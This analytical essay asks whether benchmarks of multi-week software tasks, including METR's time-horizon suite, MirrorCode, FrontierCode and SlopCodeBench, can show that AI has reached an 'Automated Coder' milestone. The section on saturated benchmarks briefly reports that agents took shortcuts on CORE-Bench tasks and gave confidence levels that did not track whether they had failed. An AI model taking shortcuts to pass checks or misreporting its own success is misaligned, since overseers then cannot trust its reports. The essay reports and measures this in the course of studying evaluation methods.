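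Of the 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 suite, 82 take people four minutes or less. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of those, so they provide almost no information about whether its time horizon is 10 hours or 20. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that five take 16 hours or more. At a 50% pass rate, a sample of five has a margin of error of roughly ±44 percentage points.

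Metavert also reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

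A benchmark made up entirely of long tasks would also lack a record of earlier progress, because older models would fail every task. The HCAST contributor ran into this after limiting METR's data to 32 private tasks out of 170. Having fewer tasks would widen the error bars by an estimated factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Models older than GPT-4 had failed all 32, so the trend covered only a third of the original period, which tripled the error in its slope again. Together, these made the error bars 6.9 times as wide. Using only those tasks and the trend for 2024 and 2025 gave an 80% interval for when AI could complete month-long tasks that ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

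Builders can avoid this problem by including short tasks too, as METR does, or by adding more long ones. METR (2026) reports that its expanded suite, with twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, gave significantly tighter intervals for recent models. Builders can therefore overcome the shortage of long tasks with enough money and effort.

Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones. METR needs tasks hard enough that the best models may fail them, and the longer tasks help provide these. But the human times remain uncertain if they are estimates.

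The existing data don't show that the time a task takes humans becomes a worse guide to its difficulty for AI as tasks get longer. Fithian found that, above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. But the data include only five tasks of 16 hours or more, which can't establish that this relationship continues to 160 hours. He recommends checking it again whenever a suite adds longer tasks.

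### Self-contained tasks and real projects

An engineer can often fix a small bug alone, but a project lasting several weeks usually involves other people. The METR author notes that most months-long work requires collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. Lee points out that the goals of real work may also change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Suppose an engineer has a 20% chance of needing a colleague's decision on any working day, independent of other days. Then 80% of one-day tasks are self-contained, but only 33% of five-day tasks and about 1% of 20-day tasks. The 20% is made up, and real interruptions aren't independent, but even a modest daily need for other people would make long, self-contained projects rare. A benchmark limited to self-contained tasks would therefore represent a smaller share of real work as its tasks got longer.

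A related problem, according to Epoch AI, is that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and AI can do many one-hour tasks, yet people still spend time on email. Someone has to know what was agreed in a meeting before they can write the email about it.

If the milestone is a whole engineering job, long tasks are more representative than short ones because they require planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. Even an artificial month-long project is more like that job than a bug fix is. But the claim that benchmark quality tends to fall as tasks get longer is only about how benchmark tasks compare with real work of the same length. A benchmark can therefore become more like the milestone as its tasks get longer, while the time horizon measured on it becomes a worse guide to how much real work AI can do. Some long work is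 also largely self-contained, such as converting a program to another language.

Figures from AI companies show a large gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. By contrast, Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a work week long on METR's updated suite.

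Part of this gap may come from how the two organisations measure human time. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its code, they will be much shorter than a newcomer's times. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users, a much larger difference than the one between the two ranges of task length.

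Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. In March the success rates were 23% for tasks of two to four hours and 13% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are fragile, especially at 80%, where the line extends far beyond the data. They suggest the gap may be growing quickly at high reliability and much more slowly at 50%.

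None of this shows that the gap grows with task length itself. To test that, researchers would need to compare benchmark tasks and real tasks at several lengths, measuring human times the same way throughout.

### One result from weeks of work

If a benchmark uses only pass-or-fail scores, a 160-hour task produces one result, just as a one-hour task does. The longer task involves far more work, but the score leaves out most of the information about how that work went.

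How much this matters depends on how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. A 160-hour task contains four 40-hour stretches, and the AI has a 50% chance of getting through each, so its chance of completing the task is 1/16, or about 6%. On ten such tasks, it has a 52% chance of failing all of them. If its horizon doubled to 80 hours, its chance of success on each task would rise to 25%.

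In METR's results, pass rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, the same AI would pass 30% of 160-hour tasks, so it would be unlikely to score zero. But doubling its horizon would raise the pass rate only to 40%, a change far too small to detect with ten tasks, so pass-or-fail scoring hides progress on either assumption.

Partial credit would recover some of the lost information, but it takes more work to design for longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27 checkpoints for tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. At the same density, a 160-hour task would need about 2,700 checkpoints. A benchmark builder could use far fewer, but would still have to predict which intermediate results every good solution must produce, which is hard because engineers can often complete a long project in very different ways.

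### Running and reporting costly tests

Organisations are likely to run an expensive test on fewer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements and that METR may skip some releases. Skipped releases leave gaps in the trend. Developers may also lose interest in a benchmark if they rarely see new results.

Higher costs probably reduce the number of results more reliably than they reduce a benchmark's prestige, because a benchmark that answers a question people care about can gain prestige despite its cost. METR's chart became famous even though the measurements were expensive and sometimes late. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's methods, notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart constantly. The forecasters behind AI 2027 called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating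 to very capable AI.

### Building a benchmark while AI improves

Long tasks also take more calendar time to create. If a builder spends six months on a benchmark and horizons double every four months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 (2<sup>1.5</sup>) in that time. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, they grow by a factor of 3.2.

According to the METR author, benchmark developers therefore mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. With a doubling time of four months, those tasks need to be 8 to 64 times as long as the current horizon. If the horizon is a work week, they would take people between eight weeks and more than a year.

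A 160-hour task takes each person about a month, and several people can work at once, so timing them is not the main delay. For a task that takes a year, the timing alone would take longer than most models remain the best available.

METR's expanded suite, released at the end of January 2026, shows how quickly new tasks can become too easy. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated and said the method needed still longer tasks. The next major update came about nine months later.

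A shortage of hard tasks can also affect decisions about safety. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limits of Anthropic's tests, the company could no longer use them to show that the model lacked a dangerous level of research ability. It relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said Claude could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The METR researcher who described this case predicted that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities. Ruling them out is harder than measuring whether a new model is better than the last, because it requires tasks that AI reliably fails.

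### Making long tasks more cheaply

Benchmark builders can make some tasks longer without much extra design work. When the task is to reproduce existing software, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 and MirrorCode, they can choose a larger program. This weakens the premise that long tasks must take much more work to write and grade, but builders still need to know how long the tasks take people in order to calculate a time horizon.

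A builder could also join several short tasks together. If an AI passes 80% of eight-hour tasks, and its successes are independent, it will pass 64% of pairs. The builder could have calculated this 16-hour score from the eight-hour score, so it adds no information. A joined task is useful only if the second part depends on decisions made in the first, and designing that dependence takes much of the effort the builder was trying to save.

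AI could soon do more to reduce the work of writing tasks. METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs that AI produced useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

AI could also estimate how long tasks take people. The forum reply that predicted falling validity suggests training AI judges on tasks with known human times, then using them to estimate the lengths of other tasks. This would remove most of the baselining cost in the table. But if nearly all the known times are under 16 hours, a judge's estimate for a 160-hour project would be an unchecked extrapolation.

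The reply also mentions using records of people's ordinary work. According to the reply, many of the new measures will probably not use human hours at all, and it is plausible that METR will be able to tell whether the following year's AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

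## Whether any benchmark of multi-week software work can be good enough

Saturating a benchmark of software tasks that take people several weeks would be strong evidence that AI had reached the Automated Coder milestone only if the tasks resembled a software company's work and the scores were accurate near the top. Someone would also have to build the benchmark before AI reached the milestone. A pessimist can doubt any of these three conditions, and each doubt would need different evidence to settle it.

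### Three versions of the pessimistic claim

One version is that nobody will build a good benchmark in time. GPT-6 Astra can already do tasks of about a work week on METR's suite. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 40 hours to 160, about a month of work, in roughly seven months. A builder who needs a year to write month-long tasks and measure how long people take to do them would finish after AI could do half of them. But the Automated Coder may need a much longer horizon than a month, which would leave builders more time. To refute this version, somebody would have to publish dozens of multi-week tasks with measured human times while the best systems still failed most of them.

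Another version is that the benchmarks will be ready in time but will saturate too early, because their tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length. Researchers could test this by taking a system that had saturated the benchmark and giving it a random sample of a company's new multi-week projects. If it completed nearly all of those too, this version would be wrong. So far, researchers have made such comparisons mainly on short tasks, where maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass automatic tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

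Flawed tasks and noise could also make it hard to tell the best systems apart. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and faulty tests make five of them impossible. A system that can do 85% of the sound tasks will score 76.5% on average, and one that can do 95% will score 85.5%. If their results are independent, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The builder would need about 150 tasks to reduce the margin to nine points. This version of the argument would be refuted for a particular benchmark if an audit found almost no faulty tasks and repeated runs clearly separated the best systems.

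### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, a benchmark of large programming tasks. In each task, an AI has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) presents the early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

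The AI gets the original program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. If the documentation is unclear, the AI can run the copy on an input and see the output. It can also check its own version against the example tests any number of times. It has no internet access.

Epoch AI grades the AI's code by moving it to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program and running hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the AI has never seen 34% of these tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of the expected outputs. An attempt succeeds only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test.

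When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs. Each model makes three attempts at each of 15 medium and large programs in each of two programming languages, for a total of 90 attempts. Scores on this version aren't comparable with the launch scores. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

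In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The upper figure is 8.5 times the lower one, or about three doublings. If horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about this one task's length equals about a year of AI progress.

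The evidence is no better for CommonMark, a precise definition of a simple notation for formatting text. The standard program for it has about 16,000 lines of C. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski called CommonMark the hardest MirrorCode task that AI could definitely do at the time. He estimated that an experienced engineer would need several weeks, but called this estimate "extremely speculative". He stressed that all of MirrorCode's estimates of how long people would take are guesses, because nobody has collected data on this.

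Contamination is another concern, since models have probably seen the source code of these public programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that AI had rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others it seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't appear to explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

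MirrorCode is partial evidence against the claim that nobody will build a multi-week benchmark in time. It appeared while its largest tasks were still too hard for AI, and its builders have many bigger programs to choose from. The largest targets Adamczewski described have roughly 100,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. The evidence is only partial because MirrorCode lacks measured human completion times.

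The benchmark also mostly avoids flawed tasks, since the original program proves that each task has a correct solution. Its main weakness is the rule that a solution must pass every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one unusual use of a minor command, so they count as failures. If a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 14%. At 99.99% per test, the chance is 82%. Real tests aren't independent, but the example shows how a tiny improvement could turn a low score into a high one.

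### Success on easy-to-verify tasks

The case that MirrorCode will saturate too early is much stronger. An engineer at a company rarely has a finished program to check every answer against. MirrorCode's tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas. In early 2026, one researcher estimated that AI's time horizon on tasks like these was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

He gives two reasons why easy checking helps AI so much. First, developers can automatically train models on tasks that are easy to check. Second, an AI can write tests as it works, change the program, see what fails and try again, so a bad decision may delay the project but rarely ruins it. On other tasks, an AI has to recognise its own mistakes, which it does less well. He thinks that AI's judgment about what is worth doing is improving considerably more slowly than its general ability to work alone.

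The researcher based this partly on his own experiments. He wrote software to coordinate AI agents and gave them two large programming projects, with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of human work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both had low-quality code, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean it up.

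He also asked the agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

This contrast supports his distinction, but the evidence is informal. He chose the projects, judged the results himself and did not disclose the projects, so nobody else can repeat the experiments. The research task also started from a well-optimised solution, which would have made progress hard for people too.

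His estimates nevertheless show that saturation might mean little. He estimates that AI's horizon is two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's. Together with the 20-fold difference, this means that AI's horizon on easy-to-verify tasks is 40 to 60 times its horizon on a company's own tasks. An AI that could do half of a company's one-day tasks could then do half of the easy-to-verify tasks that take two to three months. It could come close to saturating a benchmark of multi-week, easy-to-verify tasks and still fail most of the company's week-long projects.

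A commenter on his essay questioned whether these tasks are long in the relevant sense. The commenter imagined giving a MirrorCode-style project to a large team of people who each knew little about it and worked on it for only a few days. Each person could take a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the problem and check that everything else still worked. If the team could finish this way, the project would be a long series of short tasks. The commenter thought AI's true horizon on such work might be a few days or a week.

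The researcher largely agreed, but said an AI with a one-week horizon in this sense could still speed up AI research a lot. AI might also become unusually good at taking over half-finished work from written notes. The disagreement is then about how much of a company's work can be divided in this way. He thinks little of current AI research is straightforwardly easy to verify, though building infrastructure and making code faster come closer.

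### FrontierCode and SlopCodeBench

Some newer benchmarks test what MirrorCode leaves out. One is FrontierCode, which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published in June 2026 to measure whether maintainers would accept an AI's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours of work, which would cost at least $600,000 at $100 an hour.

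Programs check that the AI's code works, that it changes only what it should, and that the AI's own tests fail on the old code. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers treat as essential. Other solutions receive a weighted share of the points.

One FrontierCode task is to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The user would see the same text, but the solution fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Ordinary tests would miss this. The standard is strict, and Lu and colleagues give no human score for comparison. METR's maintainers rejected many human patches too, so people might score well below 100% on FrontierCode.

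Claude Opus 4.8 had the best launch scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. LLM Stats' *FrontierCode* lists a later score of 46.3% for Claude Fable 5. The best result has more than tripled if that score is for the hardest 50 tasks, but has risen by only about a third if it is for the hardest 100.

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, and it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily audit them. It also reports an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but the figure refers to wrong solutions that pass in one part of its announcement and to all grading errors in another.

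FrontierCode's tasks are not especially long, and they require smaller changes than those in some other benchmarks. Cognition made them difficult by raising the standard of quality. Builders can therefore make tasks harder without making them longer, which avoids part of the cost of timing people. But a high score would be little evidence that an AI can complete month-long projects.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI can handle the consequences of its own early decisions, an important part of long projects. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the AI sees its existing code but not its earlier conversation, and its program has to pass all the tests from earlier stages as well as the new ones. In one problem, the AI first writes a tool that searches Python files. At later stages, the tool has to support other languages, search by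 the structure of the code and repair what it finds. An AI that assumed at the start that every file would be in Python may have to rewrite much of the program.

The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. The difference between 29 stages and 32 is well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra passed the tests of core requirements at 69.4% of stages, only slightly more than GPT-5.5's 66.8%.

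AI may have made little progress on this kind of work, or some of the tests may be unfair, because agents have to infer edge cases that the instructions do not state. Hidden requirements were among the faults that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified. The builders checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but without human scores nobody knows what the highest realistic score is.

SlopCodeBench also measures how the code deteriorates. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Each function receives a weight:

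weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten simple functions that weigh 20 each. The program's erosion is 50%. If an AI adds features to the large function until it has a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, the function's weight rises to 360 and the program's erosion rises to 64%.

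Erosion increased in 77% of the AI attempts. Asking for better code reduced erosion at the start but did not slow its growth. AI code was on average twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, but this comparison is weaker than a human baseline because the people who wrote those projects were not solving the same problems. Still, erosion matters over weeks of work, and passing tests can hide it.

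The problems are probably much shorter than several weeks. GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each stage, or about half an hour on a typical problem. Orlanski, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, leads the project with support from the US government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and from Snorkel AI, a data company that hosts the leaderboard.

### The benchmarks compared

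The table rates METR's suite (early 2026 version), MirrorCode and SlopCodeBench as tests of progress toward the Automated Coder.

| Criterion | METR's suite | MirrorCode | SlopCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative tasks | Mixed: varied technical work, but self-contained and without colleagues | Poor: the AI can consult a finished program | Mixed: requirements change, but the programs are small |
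| Low cost | Poor: timing people on long tasks is expensive | Poor: one run on a large task cost $2,600 | Good: about $760 to test GPT-6 Astra |
| Human baselines | Mixed: good for short tasks, but only 5 of the 31 longest have measured times | Poor: the times are guesses | Poor: no human times or scores |
| Test-retest reliability | Poor for the best models: Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Mixed: three attempts at each task, but only 15 programs | Mixed: 196 stages, but they belong to only 36 problems |
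| Continuous scoring | Mixed: a smooth scale built from passes and failures | Poor: failed attempts usually pass at least 90% of tests but get no credit | Good: partial solve rates and measures of code quality |
| Prestige | Good: Witkin notes how widely people share METR's chart | Mixed: respected builders, but a short record | Mixed: a public leaderboard, but a short record |

None of the three benchmarks does well on both representativeness and human baselines, the two criteria that connect a score to a milestone. These ratings depend on the milestone. If the milestone were an AI that could rebuild any precisely specified program, MirrorCode's tasks would be highly representative.

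Running all three benchmarks together would have limited value. A system that can complete long tasks with exact instructions, handle short tasks with changing requirements, and write small patches that maintainers accept might still fail at a project that is long, vague and changing all at once.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham said that people expect too much from benchmarks. He recommends concluding only that AI can do tasks like those in the test. If AI saturated MirrorCode, a company would know that it could have AI write precisely specified programs of that size. Burnham argues that this would help someone deciding whether to dismiss all their software engineers, because they could ask how much of the engineers' work is of that kind.

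Adamczewski is less confident, because it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer half of GPQA's science questions to have much larger economic effects than it did. He suspects that long, real tasks are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, though he still considers benchmarks useful.

Burnham's advice is sound, but following it means largely accepting the pessimist's point about milestones. Someone who draws a narrower conclusion from saturation needs more evidence from other sources before concluding that the Automated Coder has arrived.

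A saturated benchmark can also measure things other than the success rate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code of a scientific paper and report a result. Once agents could solve nearly all of its 45 tasks, the researchers read records of the agents' work and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. This suggests that an audit before release may miss many of the faults that affect scores near the top of the scale.

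The corrected version has 39 tasks and is still saturated, but agents with the same accuracy differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The harness also had a large effect on accuracy. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 51.3% in one made for the benchmark.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. An employer would have to supervise an agent that can't tell when it has failed. These measurements help people compare and use AI, but they can't fix a benchmark whose tasks are unlike the milestone.

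Burnham also replies that any useful task can become a benchmark if AI still fails it after half a day of serious effort by the tester. For very long projects, Epoch AI suggests asking AI to write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run) that is as reliable and efficient as commonly used ones. The speed of the compiled programs would give a continuous score with plenty of room for improvement.

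Builders are therefore unlikely to run out of hard tasks while AI still falls short of the milestone. But half a day is too short to test a multi-week task properly, since an AI may work for 19 days, as in the largest MirrorCode run. If builders choose tasks because current AI fails them, the collection may also overrepresent odd weaknesses that future models could fix without getting much closer to replacing engineers.

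### Substitutes for benchmark scores

Some researchers propose measuring a task by its cost instead of by human time. The cost would be

total cost = hourly wage × human hours + spending on AI

For example, if an engineer paid $100 an hour spent 10 hours supervising an AI run that cost $251, the total would be $1,251. People providing human baselines could use AI as they normally do, which matters because few people want to spend weeks programming without it. According to an online proposal for this measure, MirrorCode's builders could not obtain human baselines. Cost is also continuous, and it can include reviews and work passed between colleagues.

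The main problem is that the scale changes over time. If AI prices fall, the same task becomes cheaper even though it is no easier. The proposal includes separate sets of tasks for different dates, but forecasters would have to connect the sets to see a trend. Price may also be a poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, the amount a customer paid had little relation to how hard the job was for AI. Pricing the tasks also doesn't fix an unrepresentative selection.

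Uplift trials compare people working with and without AI. Nadgir and colleagues ran one in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers, in 50 sessions of up to three hours. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, and the real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the time limit. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions with AI. But the sample was small and unusual, since all five participants had helped design the study, and the researchers had no verified answers to check the results against.

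A trial like this includes its own human baseline, gives a continuous result, and can use real work as its tasks, but it is expensive and slow. If the same trial used tasks that took 160 hours without AI and half as long with it, the 50 sessions would take about 6,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $100 an hour. The model tested might be outdated by the time the results came out. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote that METR's earlier method for such trials had become less reliable and that the organisation was considering surveys and records of ordinary work instead.

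A trial with a human in every session also can't show directly whether AI could do the work without one. Forecasters would still have to decide how large a speed-up implies that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone.

Staff surveys are much cheaper and faster. The 16 researchers Anthropic surveyed knew the real work, including the parts that are hard to put in a benchmark. But even if all 16 gave the same answer, up to 17% of similar researchers might disagree, at 95% confidence. People are also poor at judging how much AI helps them, as Adamczewski acknowledged. Outsiders may reasonably distrust a company's survey of its own employees, especially if the answer affects whether the company can release a product. Surveys are useful for noticing that something has changed, but they are weak evidence that AI has reached a particular milestone.

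Real projects are the most representative option. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance jobs, people compare AI's work with work that a customer accepted. CRUX, a group of researchers, tests AI in real settings where no program can grade the result. To test software work, a company could give the same new project to several AI models, each working in a separate copy of its code. Its engineers could then judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the company's own team also did the project, the team's time and results would provide a baseline.

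Such a test would be expensive. With 20 projects, five models and 16 hours of review for each result, reviewers would spend 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the cost of the AI or the human team. Twenty projects would also give a large margin of error. To see a trend, testers would have to run some older models on each new batch of projects. An outside evaluator would have to choose the projects, because a company that picked its own could leave out the ones its AI handled badly.
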